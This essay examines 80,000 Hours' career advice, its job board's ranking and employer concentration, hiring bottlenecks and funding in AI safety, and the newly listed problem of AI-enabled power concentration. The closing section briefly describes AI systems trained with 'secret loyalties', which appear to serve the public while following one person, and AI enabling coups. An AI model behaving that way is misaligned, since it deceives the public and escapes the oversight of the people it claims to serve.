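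Vacancies also reflect employers' demand rather than readers' choices. A better test would compare applications for policy jobs and technical jobs before and after August 2024, though news could also affect applications. In February 2025, as the Trump administration looked for federal jobs to cut, more people searched the job board for work in Washington, although 80,000 Hours had not changed its advice.

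### Randomised trials

The closest thing to a decisive test comes from animal advocacy. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, randomly chose which applicants to help and compared them with the rest. Its paper *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* covers a one-hour advising call, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and a nine-week online course.

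| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited at random | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10%, and 42 completed all of it |

The other applicants received an apology saying the service was unavailable. Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans and what they had done since. The organisation found tentative signs that both services helped, though neither had much effect on attitudes and the effect of calls on career plans was not statistically significant. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was significant.

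The main difficulty was that more people in the control groups failed to answer the final survey. Suppose the service had no effect, and 10 of the 60 people in each group changed careers. In the invited group, 50 people reply, including all 10 who changed. In the control group, only 30 reply, including 3 who changed. The service will then seem to have doubled the rate of career changes from 10% to 20%.

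Animal Advocacy Careers therefore also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. It found those results promising too, but they relied on subjective judgements and covered at most 13 months. A commenter suggested repeating the exercise with raters who don't know which group each person was in.

The trial of calls was also too small to detect a modest effect. With 67 people in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 42% in the share who changed jobs, but it could easily have missed a rise to 30%. On balance, the results suggest that advice works, but only weakly. Economists have run larger trials with ordinary job-seekers, but 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published one of its own advising.

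Data on rejected applicants could reveal a good deal about how much advising calls change careers. If advisers scored every application and offered calls to everyone above a fixed mark, people just above and just below it would be nearly alike except for the call, so a sudden difference in their later careers would show its effect. But advisers turn people down for different reasons. Some are already doing excellent work and need little help, while others are first-year students who would do better to read the career guide. Without a common score, comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected could make advice look more or less effective than it is.

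Choosing at random which borderline applicants to advise would avoid this. If 80,000 Hours offered calls to a random half of 1,000 such applicants, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 28% in the share who changed jobs. The 500 calls would take less than five months at the 2024 rate, and advisers would have made many of them anyway. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, since calls might help stronger applicants by a different amount.

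A trial of calls would not measure the effect of the ranking. To do that, 80,000 Hours could show visitors the same problems in different orders, then record which profiles they open and which problems those who later apply for advice want to work on. It has already tested different covers for its book and different ways of ordering vacancies on its job board. It could limit the experiment to problems it considers close in value, so that nobody saw an order its staff thought clearly wrong. If many more readers chose a problem when it was listed first, that would be direct evidence that the order influences their choices.

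## Job boards and the concentration of applicants on a few employers

A ranking of problems doesn't tell readers which job to apply for, and many of them look for one on the 80,000 Hours job board. Which jobs the editors list could spread applicants across hundreds of employers or send most of them to a few famous AI companies. The listed vacancies are fairly spread out across employers, but there is much less evidence about where people apply.

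The board also reaches people who haven't read the advice. In 2022 it was the second most common way into the website, after the homepage, according to *Open position*, 80,000 Hours' advertisement for someone to run the board.

### How editors choose and order vacancies

80,000 Hours lists jobs that help with its top problems directly or prepare people to work on them. The editors regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They usually spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they know the employer and the type of role. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult outsiders.

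This method favours employers the editors already know. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the board may under-represent new organisations, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and problems its staff know less about. It tells readers to treat a listing as a good sign but to infer nothing from a job's absence. However, people who search only the board will not see the unlisted jobs.

Users can sort vacancies by publication date, by closing date, or by either of two formulas that combine a vacancy's age with the editors' rating of it:

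score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) / *d*^*p*

Here *d* is the vacancy's age in working days, starting at 1, and *p* is 1.8 in one formula and 1.1 in the other. The table shows how quickly a vacancy's score falls.

| Working day | Share of first-day score left, *p* = 1.8 | Share of first-day score left, *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 4% |

On its tenth working day, a vacancy appears above a new one only if its rating plus one is about 63 times the same sum for the new vacancy under the first formula, or 13 times under the second. Both formulas help employers that advertise often, because those employers nearly always have a new vacancy near the top.

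80,000 Hours tested other ways of ranking vacancies in late 2025 and concluded that its existing method performed best, but didn't say how it measured performance. If it measured clicks, the test doesn't show which ranking would best spread applicants across employers.

Editors can also draw attention to particular employers. kush kan, a former head of the board, told Forum readers that 80,000 Hours planned to highlight the organisations it most recommended. After shifting its focus to AGI in 2025, 80,000 Hours experimented with tags for the most important roles. It also rebuilt its page of recommended employers to focus on organisations with promising openings in work on AGI, rather than the top organisations in each problem area.

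### How the board narrowed

After the shift, staff spent less time looking for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and relied more on outside evaluators. They accepted that they might miss less established organisations.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours went further and announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior roles in those three areas. The board's manager said that AI had advanced faster than expected that year, and that experienced people would do much more good in work related to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. The board's coverage of biosecurity, nuclear security and building effective altruism stayed the same.

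The board also kept entry-level and junior jobs in the three areas, and its manager planned to relax the criteria for them slightly. 80,000 Hours values these jobs partly as training for later work on AI. It acknowledges that the employers see their value differently, since a global health charity presumably hopes its new recruits will stay in global health.

80,000 Hours expected to lose few users, because about 88% of those who had used the board since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. Another 8% had clicked only or mostly on other roles, and 4% had clicked on a balance of the two. These figures are partly due to staff promoting AI roles during that period. Still, AI-related roles made up only about 23% of the board's vacancies in 2024, so users' interests were probably much narrower than the range of jobs on offer.

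The announcement also answers the objection that some people are better suited to other problems. It argues that how well a person fits a type of role usually doesn't depend on the problem, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This is reasonable for an office manager, but not for a vaccine researcher or a vet. If most readers do fit AI work about as well as anything else, their different talents will do little to spread them across problems or keep them out of a crowded field.

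### Which employers advertise most

The best evidence on employers comes from an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 by a fellow on a programme for people who help the AI safety field grow. The analysis used data from the board's manager and covered 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. The postings came from 540 organisations, most of which the fellow had never heard of.

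| Employer | Postings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) | 645 | 18% |
| – Anthropic alone | 253 | 7% |
| 53 non-profits | 440 | 12% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 11% |
| – UK AI Security Institute alone | 215 | 6% |
| Universities | 229 | 6% |
| Employers outside these groups | 1,954 | 53% |

The six companies and the UK institute account for almost a quarter of the postings, although they make up little more than 1% of the employers. The other 533 organisations posted about five vacancies each in three years.

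The vacancies are not very concentrated among employers by the usual standards of labour economics. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all employers' shares. The index cannot exceed the largest employer's share, so if Anthropic posted the most vacancies, it is below 0.07. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

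The fellow's figures show that the six companies account for a much larger share of some kinds of work than of others.

| Skill | All postings | At the six AI companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 683 | 314 | 46% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 253 | 33% |
| Research | 1,571 | 239 | 15% |
| Policy | 890 | 90 | 10% |

Researchers and policy specialists have many alternatives to the big companies, while people who want to do security work have relatively few. If researchers all apply to the same three companies, it is therefore not for lack of other vacancies.

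The order of the listings may partly explain why applicants concentrate on a few employers. Anthropic posted about 1.6 vacancies a week, while the average non-profit in the analysis posted one every 19 weeks. Anyone who sorts by date and looks at only the first page will see Anthropic regularly but will rarely see any particular small non-profit.

The 80,000 Hours page of featured employers looks more concentrated than the three-year totals. In 2026 it showed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, together about a third of the roughly 280 open roles counted on the page. Their true share is probably somewhat lower, because the page gives no number for some employers. FAR AI, a research non-profit, had 17 open roles, Apollo Research had 11 and Redwood Research had 5.

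All these figures cover only the jobs 80,000 Hours chose to list. Many jobs never appear on the board, and the fellow expected senior jobs to be especially under-represented because employers often fill them without advertising.

### From listings to hires

The number of clicks on the board has grown much faster than the number of vacancies.

| Year | Vacancies | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
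| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Some of the growth may come from a better website, which makes people more likely to click but not more likely to apply. Competition has also grown elsewhere. *Recruiter Insights for April 2026* (2026), from the British charity job board CharityJob, reports an average of 55 clicks on the "Apply" button per job in the first quarter of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier. This is not directly comparable with the 175, because people click "Apply" only when they are close to applying. But the increase suggests that some of the crowding has nothing to do with advice about world problems.

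An average of 175 clicks per vacancy could also come from very different patterns. If 100 vacancies receive 17,500 clicks, each might get 175, or ten vacancies at famous employers might get half of the clicks, or 875 each, while the other 90 get about 97 each. 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published click figures for each employer, so we can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

Clicks, listings and hires are also no substitute for counts of applications. One listing may cover several jobs, or no specific job. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks OpenAI's vacancies, showed that the longest-open listing was for a safety researcher and had been up for 3.2 years. It looks more like an ongoing call for applicants than an advertisement for a single job.

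Applications can be concentrated on one employer even when hires are evenly spread. Suppose two organisations each advertise one job, and 500 people apply to one and five to the other. Each hires one person, so listings and hires are split equally, although 99% of the applications went to one organisation.

At least 142 people found opportunities through the board in 2024, including jobs, volunteer projects and grants. That is one person for every 39 vacancies, or one for every 13 if the true number was three times as high.

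80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, 20.8% of the top candidates came from the job board. That is a large share for one website, though employers who had good results from the board may have been more willing to answer. Most of the top candidates still came from elsewhere. Similarly, roughly half of the people hired for the jobs the headhunting team searches for were never in its database.

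Employers also reported that the board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. Their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so the extra applications seem to have been a nuisance but not to have driven good candidates away. The survey covered only employers, so it didn't measure the burden on applicants.

### Vacancies that few people apply for

Staff at 80,000 Hours doubt that most of the jobs on its board are crowded, and one of them explained why in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about how hard it is to get a job in the movement. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, and one hiring round for advisers at 80,000 Hours drew about 500. But the board had 715 jobs at the time, and the staff member estimated that only 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves part of effective altruism. That is too few for every job to get hundreds of applications, so many probably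 get very few from the movement, or none.

If 1,500 job seekers in the movement each apply for ten of the 715 jobs, they send 15,000 applications, or about 21 per job. If 20 popular jobs get 500 each, the other 695 get about seven each. A reader who has already applied for several of the popular jobs would probably do better to try some of the others.

But a job that few effective altruists apply for may still get many applications. 80,000 Hours reaches far more people than the movement contains, and jobs in government or at AI companies also attract people who have never heard of the board. The staff member was guessing about numbers that only employers know. Even so, the argument is a good reason not to judge the whole board by its most famous vacancies. Another staff member agreed, and added that almost all jobs with a large impact are outside effective altruism organisations.

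### The dispute over OpenAI

Some critics object mainly to where the board sends people. In 2024 a post on the Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board. The post accused the company of promising a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly advanced AI, providing far less, and then disbanding the team. It also objected to agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed.

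The critic accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a good understanding of the company might do useful work there, but thought a job board was the wrong way to recruit for such a difficult role because it reaches people who have neither.

The board's manager replied that they had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a role doesn't mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work. The manager argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is safer if it succeeds. For safety research roles, the manager relied mainly on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and would reconsider if the teams' published work didn't match.

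Several commenters thought this was too trusting, since their complaint was that OpenAI had broken its word. Others said that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement regardless of the disclaimer. One doubted that anyone who would do good work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them it was hiring. On this view, the listing mainly reassures people who already know about the company but are hesitating to join.

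The board helps readers choose among OpenAI's jobs, though the commenter is right that the company needs no publicity. FirstIn counted 749 open jobs at OpenAI in August 2026, and the board's page of featured employers lists 28. This selection of about one job in 27 could keep a safety-minded applicant from taking one that mostly speeds up AI development. How useful it is depends on how carefully the editors choose, and they normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy from an employer they know.

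80,000 Hours changed its disclaimers after the discussion, and its current warning is much blunter. It says it has concerns about OpenAI's safety record and does "not recommend almost any roles" there. It lists only safety, policy and security roles, because it thinks OpenAI might build AGI in the next decade and such work could then be extremely important. It invites anyone with an offer from OpenAI to ask for advice. OpenAI's entry links to further reading, including 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which staff substantially updated in 2024.

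The argument resumed in 2025, when the organisation's film about *AI 2027* brought many newcomers to the website. One viewer, an academic who had worked with OpenAI researchers on a report about trustworthy AI, followed the links from the film to the job board and found that three of the first five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic thought that years of recommending such jobs had drained universities of people who could advise governments and criticise the companies from outside. Funders had also lost interest in academic work, because the exciting research seemed to be happening inside the companies.

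This is the most serious form of the complaint about concentration, because it is about the effect on everyone else when talented people go to the same few places. The viewer offered personal experience instead of figures. High salaries and access to the best models would have attracted many of these people even without the job board. The viewer also suggested some easy changes, such as putting the company jobs in a separate category or asking people a few questions before showing them. The board's manager said that 80,000 Hours doesn't list jobs developing more capable models at these companies, and wouldn't list a job it considered harmful just because its readers might do less damage in it than someone else would.

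Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three workers fired by OpenAI say it punished them for speaking out about safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. If the workers are right, a safety job at OpenAI is less valuable than it appears from the job description, because part of its value is being able to raise concerns.

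### Whether other boards give a second opinion

A job board can list a good employer that another board overlooks, but only if its editors do their own search. Some groups have stopped doing this. For example, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working on AI Safety* says it no longer maintains a job board and recommends 80,000 Hours' board, which has a wider range. This avoids duplicated work but leaves one fewer group of editors deciding which AI safety jobs people see.

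There is more choice outside AI, and 80,000 Hours now links more prominently to three other boards. Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good each run one. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the third, the Opportunities Board, which covers every cause the effective altruism movement works on. It used to focus on internships, volunteering and part-time work, but began listing full-time jobs in April 2026. By July it had about 7,900 visitors a month, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025.

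In a survey, 48% of the Opportunities Board's visitors weren't using other popular boards, such as those of 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, to find jobs in effective altruism, so it reaches people the others miss. Its choice of jobs is less independent than its audience, because it gets many of its full-time vacancies with help from those two organisations. The Opportunities Board has also advertised a post at OpenAI, investigating the risk of AI systems that improve themselves, and labelled it a direct way to have a high impact. Visitors to the Opportunities Board could still have found that job if 80,000 Hours had removed OpenAI from its own board.

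## Whether the field lacks people or places for them

In February 2026 Nick, a job seeker, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why strong candidates kept being turned down if the world's most pressing problems needed more people (*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, 2026). Nick wrote that every new vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nick also asked how a field could be neglected when so many people applied for its jobs, and why organisations with money didn't create more positions.

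Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the specific skills or detailed knowledge of AI safety that a role requires. Organisations may also have no managers free to take on more people, because coordinating a growing staff is very difficult.

Nick thought both reasons supported the complaint. He argued that an employer with 300 good applicants can hold out for someone who needs no training only because applicants are plentiful. During the pandemic, he said, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired people who didn't quite fit and trained them. He also thought that if a lack of managers stops organisations growing, funders should pay for managers and training. Another commenter asked whether the field needed more jobs before it appealed for more people.

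Ebenezer Dukakis compared these appeals to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers. Hearing that the tacos really are delicious won't make people who drove across town feel better. The restaurant can keep advertising, but it should say how many tacos it has.

The comparison with technology companies is the weakest part of this argument, since a team of ten may not survive bad hires that a company with thousands of engineers can. The point about advertising is much stronger. The commenter Ula Zarosa doubted that employers could describe the odds without discouraging the rare people they need. Losing those people would do real harm if a few applicants are far better than the rest, which is a reason to word the warning carefully, but applicants still need to know the odds before they give up a job.

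Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims:

- The problem needs more work.
- Employers want more staff.
- The next applicant will find a job.

A problem can need more work even when nobody is hiring people to do it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and people can't apply to organisations that haven't been founded yet. Employers can also want staff but reject every applicant. Nick asked about applicants' chances, while Barnes mainly explained why employers can be short of staff and still turn good people away.

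### Research and the shortage of mentors

Most people who enter AI safety research do so through a fellowship, a few months of training in which they work on a project with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's then-unpublished research. Even so, it estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026.

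Acceptance rates vary. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, one of the best-known programmes, puts its acceptance rate at 5% to 8%.

These rates also understate a person's chance of getting a place somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. If there were 33 applications for each place and each person applied to five programmes, about 15% of people would get a place.

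Getting a job after a fellowship may be harder. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of all fellows in 2026 did the same, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, but McAleese's growth rates imply only about 300 extra full-time posts a year. Some fellows will take a second fellowship or return to a degree, and McAleese's count probably misses some jobs. Still, the gap is so large that probably well under 80% of this year's fellows will soon have a permanent job in the field.

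MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out what employers needed. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more.

The number of supervisors limits the field's absorption capacity, or how many newcomers it can put to useful work. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors at a time, and a junior takes two years to become independent. The field can train 200 juniors at once, so 100 can start each year. If 1,000 good people apply in a year, 900 will be turned away, and a larger salary budget won't change that. If a quarter of the juniors who become independent go on to supervise, the field gains 25 supervisors a year, and each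 year's gain raises the annual intake by 25.

Scarce supervision also leads employers to prefer applicants who can already work alone over those who might become better researchers with help. MATS calls the result "hyper-selectivity". A supervisor with eight hours a week to spare can take eight people who need one hour each, but only two who need four hours each.

Employers with so little time for supervision also want to avoid hiring mistakes. The interviewees gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from someone they trusted in the field, and found publications and job interviews less informative. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, though some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

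Apart from the lack of mentors, internal limits on headcount stopped some large organisations from hiring more people, even though they had room for them. The leading AI companies often move engineers from other teams into jobs that involve adding safety methods to products, so those jobs may never be open to a fellow.

MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and summarised impressions instead of counting answers. It also trains researchers, so it has an interest in how employers see fellowships. But its main finding is unfavourable to its own programme, since it suggests that the field already has many of the junior people MATS trains.

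Some fellowships leave places empty despite thousands of applications. Their selectors may be right that nobody else was good enough, but they may also miss good people, because they have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes tell rejected applicants if they met the standard, and let those who came close at one programme skip the first stage of selection at another.

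### Operations, field-building and policy

The same pattern is even clearer in operations and field-building, which includes running fellowships, advising people on careers and connecting organisations. Vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers find that almost none are suitable. The evidence for this is anecdotal. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers and field-builders who know it well. Experienced heads of operations are especially scarce, and an organisation without one may be unable to hire more researchers.

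Employers may be making the shortage worse by looking in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that almost no groups of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing this work for decades and employ tens of thousands of people. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas management experience takes years. If they are right, employers who insist on knowledge of the field are rejecting experienced candidates for lacking something they could learn quickly.

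*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes what this is like for an applicant. Marais, a freelance web designer already concerned about how AI was changing that work, became worried about existential risks after watching 80,000 Hours' film about *AI 2027*. Advisers at two other organisations said the field needed Marais's skills, but Marais rarely saw that need on job boards. After six months, Marais had nearly finished two unpaid projects for AI safety groups and had some promising leads, but no paid contract.

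A commenter on that post said people should stop describing the field as short of generalists, or should at least say "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire some, agreed with the aim but found it hard to achieve. West said that putting "senior" in the title would deter talented young people, and that asking for "highly skilled" applicants would mostly test their self-confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names works better, but West acknowledged that it excludes people outside that network. Accurate advertising is harder than the taco example suggests, though employers could at least publish how many people applied and what those they hired had done before.

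In policy, there is too little data to tell whether people or posts are scarcer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance, with perhaps several hundred people finishing each year. It found almost no current public information on what policy employers need, and the fullest account dated from 2023. MATS also did fewer interviews in this area. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, and that they would learn more by working in it than by reading.

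Policy jobs are also tied to places and nationalities. A European citizen in Brussels can't easily fill a post in Washington that requires American citizenship and a security clearance. One city could have too few candidates while another has too many, and a single ranking of career paths wouldn't show the difference.

### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which projects get money, so a shortage of them can hold back hiring elsewhere. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell, a former AI safety grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. That estimate may already be too low, since Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, reports that Coefficient Giving alone had 43 grants staff on AI-focused teams by November.

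In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (May 2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended a hiring deadline because of "insufficient applications". By lukeprog's account, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that money would usually sit unspent for another year if the organisation hired one person fewer. In June, however, a commenter posted what appeared to be the same round's rejection email, which said that over 1,500 people had applied.

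The blogger Scott Alexander had already objected to appeals of this kind, saying that thousands of clever people put a lot of effort into applying and the organisation then says it didn't mean any of them. He had understood that grantmakers needed about six years' experience and thought advertisements should say so. lukeprog replied that some of the jobs suited new graduates, several of whom had quickly done well, but that the team could take only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers. A later commenter pointed out that the graduates lukeprog named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

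Other readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up. lukeprog answered that it doesn't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce. This is reasonable if weaker grantmakers would need a lot of supervision or fund harmful projects. But if one more person really allows $30 million to be put to good use, someone slightly below the standard could still be very valuable, and so could another manager. lukeprog didn't estimate how much supervision a weaker hire would need or how much harm they might do.

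The 1,500 applications show that an employer can be short of staff and still turn down nearly every applicant. They don't prove that the shortage was imaginary, because nobody outside the organization knows how many of the applicants could have done the work.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that limited capacity could delay much of the new funding for years. It discloses that it draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving staff and that its writer used to work there, so its agreement with lukeprog is not independent evidence.

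### How much experience employers want

80,000 Hours and an independent count of vacancies give rather different impressions of how open the field is to beginners. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, Barnes and Todd asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. These employers had most trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several said one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough to get hired, except in technical research.

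Barnes found the answers encouraging and told newsletter readers that often all they needed was initiative and a willingness to learn. The same issue, sent to about half a million subscribers, mentioned more than 300 AI safety jobs on the board. The summary doesn't include percentages or how Barnes and Todd chose the 38 people. They also asked what could be enough to get hired, rather than what the people hired had.

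AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 roles open on 17 June 2026, taken from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title such as director or head.

This sample is also small, and covers only organisations whose vacancies a computer can read. A job counted as open to beginners if its title indicated this or if it required no more than two years' experience. Roughly half of the jobs had neither a junior nor a senior label, and only 11 of the 69 listed a minimum number of years, the median being four. Some of the unlabelled jobs may well suit the people with one to three years' experience whom the survey describes. But employers may leave many senior jobs unadvertised, as 80,000 Hours also noted in 2025, so the true share of senior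 jobs may be higher.

The two sources are compatible if "early-career" means someone who has already worked for a few years. They are much less encouraging for someone leaving university. The career paths that 80,000 Hours labels as key bottlenecks, including field-building, grantmaking and scaling organisations, match the shortages employers report. But the shortages are mostly of experienced people, so a beginner who chooses one of these paths because of its label may have to compete with many other applicants.

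### Whether new money has created posts

Funding for AI safety grew very quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, because some money passes through two funders and some of the 2026 figures are targets.

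The money has paid for new jobs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes one of the largest additions, a new alignment research organisation hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff.

| Organisation | Funding | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient Giving | New organisation, with $52 million of the grant depending on hiring and computing needs |
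| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Expanding its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity |
| BlueDot Impact | $71 million raised in total | From 6 to 20 staff in six months, with about 50 planned within a year |

Nobody has published the total number of new jobs. If each post costs $500,000 a year, the extra $1.3 billion or so would pay about 2,600 people for a year, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field. The real number must be much smaller, because many grants cover several years and some of the money goes to computing. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to raise salaries to compete for the best people, which makes jobs more attractive but doesn't create more of them.

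Some of the money also brings in more applicants. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all that year, and pays people up to $200,000 to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year. It has also added a track for founders and field-builders, which better matches the shortages employers describe. If the number of job seekers grows as fast as the number of jobs, an applicant's chances stay the same.

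In September, Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time was the main limit on its own growth. By mid-October, its careers page listed no open roles, only a form for expressing interest. It may have finished a hiring round, or needed time to train the people it had just hired.

### AI that does junior work

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Their teams were starting to use AI agents that could build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted badly designed code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but expected people who could invent new agendas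 to become more valuable.

That forecast may be too slow. By May 2026, according to lukeprog, many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research and development within a year or two. Resolution plans to combine researchers with large amounts of computing power for what it calls "semiautomated" alignment research, so part of its grant can pay for either more people or more work by AI systems.

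There is little evidence yet of the effect on beginners in AI safety. Fast AI Startup Jobs' *Entry-Level AI Startup Jobs in August 2026* (2026) found that only 325 of 28,414 open jobs at AI start-ups, about 1%, were entry-level. The count comes from a job board's blog, covers companies that mostly don't work on safety, and has no earlier figure for comparison. Economists also disagree, according to the blog, about whether AI or a weak job market explains the recent fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

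Automation could increase or reduce absorption capacity. Suppose each of the 100 senior researchers in the example field replaces one of their two juniors with AI agents. Only 50 juniors can start each year, and the field later gains half as many new supervisors. But if AI tools helped juniors become independent in one year instead of two, the original 100 supervisors could take on 200 a year. The MATS interviews point towards reduced capacity, at least for engineers.

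The risk is greatest for people who need long training for work that AI may soon do. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, near the end of the period those employers had in mind. An experienced manager who moves into the field now could be supervising people within months.

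## What happens when digital minds and power concentration are listed

AI safety has more applicants than its employers and mentors can take on, so it would help if some applicants chose other problems. 80,000 Hours can encourage this by revising its list. It recently promoted two problems with only a few dozen people working on each: the use of AI to concentrate power, and the moral status of AI systems. Researchers were already working on both before 80,000 Hours listed them, but both fields are still too small to take more than a few of the people who want to work in AI safety.

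### Extreme power concentration

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers who obey, officials who cooperate and workers who keep paying taxes. If AI systems did all this work, the few people who controlled them could rule with hardly anyone's help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways this could happen, which might reinforce one another. A group could use AI to seize a government or an army. The group could grow so rich that governments no longer mattered. It could weaken other people's ability to understand what was happening and organise against it.

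One worry is "secret loyalties", where developers train an AI system that appears to work for the public but follows one person's wishes. Small groups have taken over countries before, as when 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. But rulers who took power with AI might never need popular support, and their systems could keep enforcing their wishes after the rulers died.

80,000 Hours used to cover a similar problem under "risks of stable totalitarianism", which it listed as an emerging challenge outside its top group. It published the first version of the new profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, in April 2025, according to the audio edition of *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025). That version was short and drew largely on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a research paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In June 80,000 Hours put the problem near the top of its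 list, and Hadshar later wrote the much longer profile now on the website. By January 2026 the problem ranked second, according to a copy of the list in Small Wars Journal (2026). In the 2026 career guide, Todd describes the top three problems as nearly tied.

80,000 Hours dropped the old title to focus on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent, including some that fall short of totalitarianism. The small number of people working on the problem was a reason for its high rank, but not for the new title. That number depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Very few people work on the extreme concentration of power that AI might cause, although many judges, campaigners and academics try to limit ordinary concentrations of power.

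80,000 Hours also warned that the problem might prove less pressing if the world dealt with the others on the list, because it might not then add much danger. In the current profile, 80,000 Hours considers whether concentrated power could make AI safer, since a developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners. It concludes that the overall effect on other AI risks is unclear.

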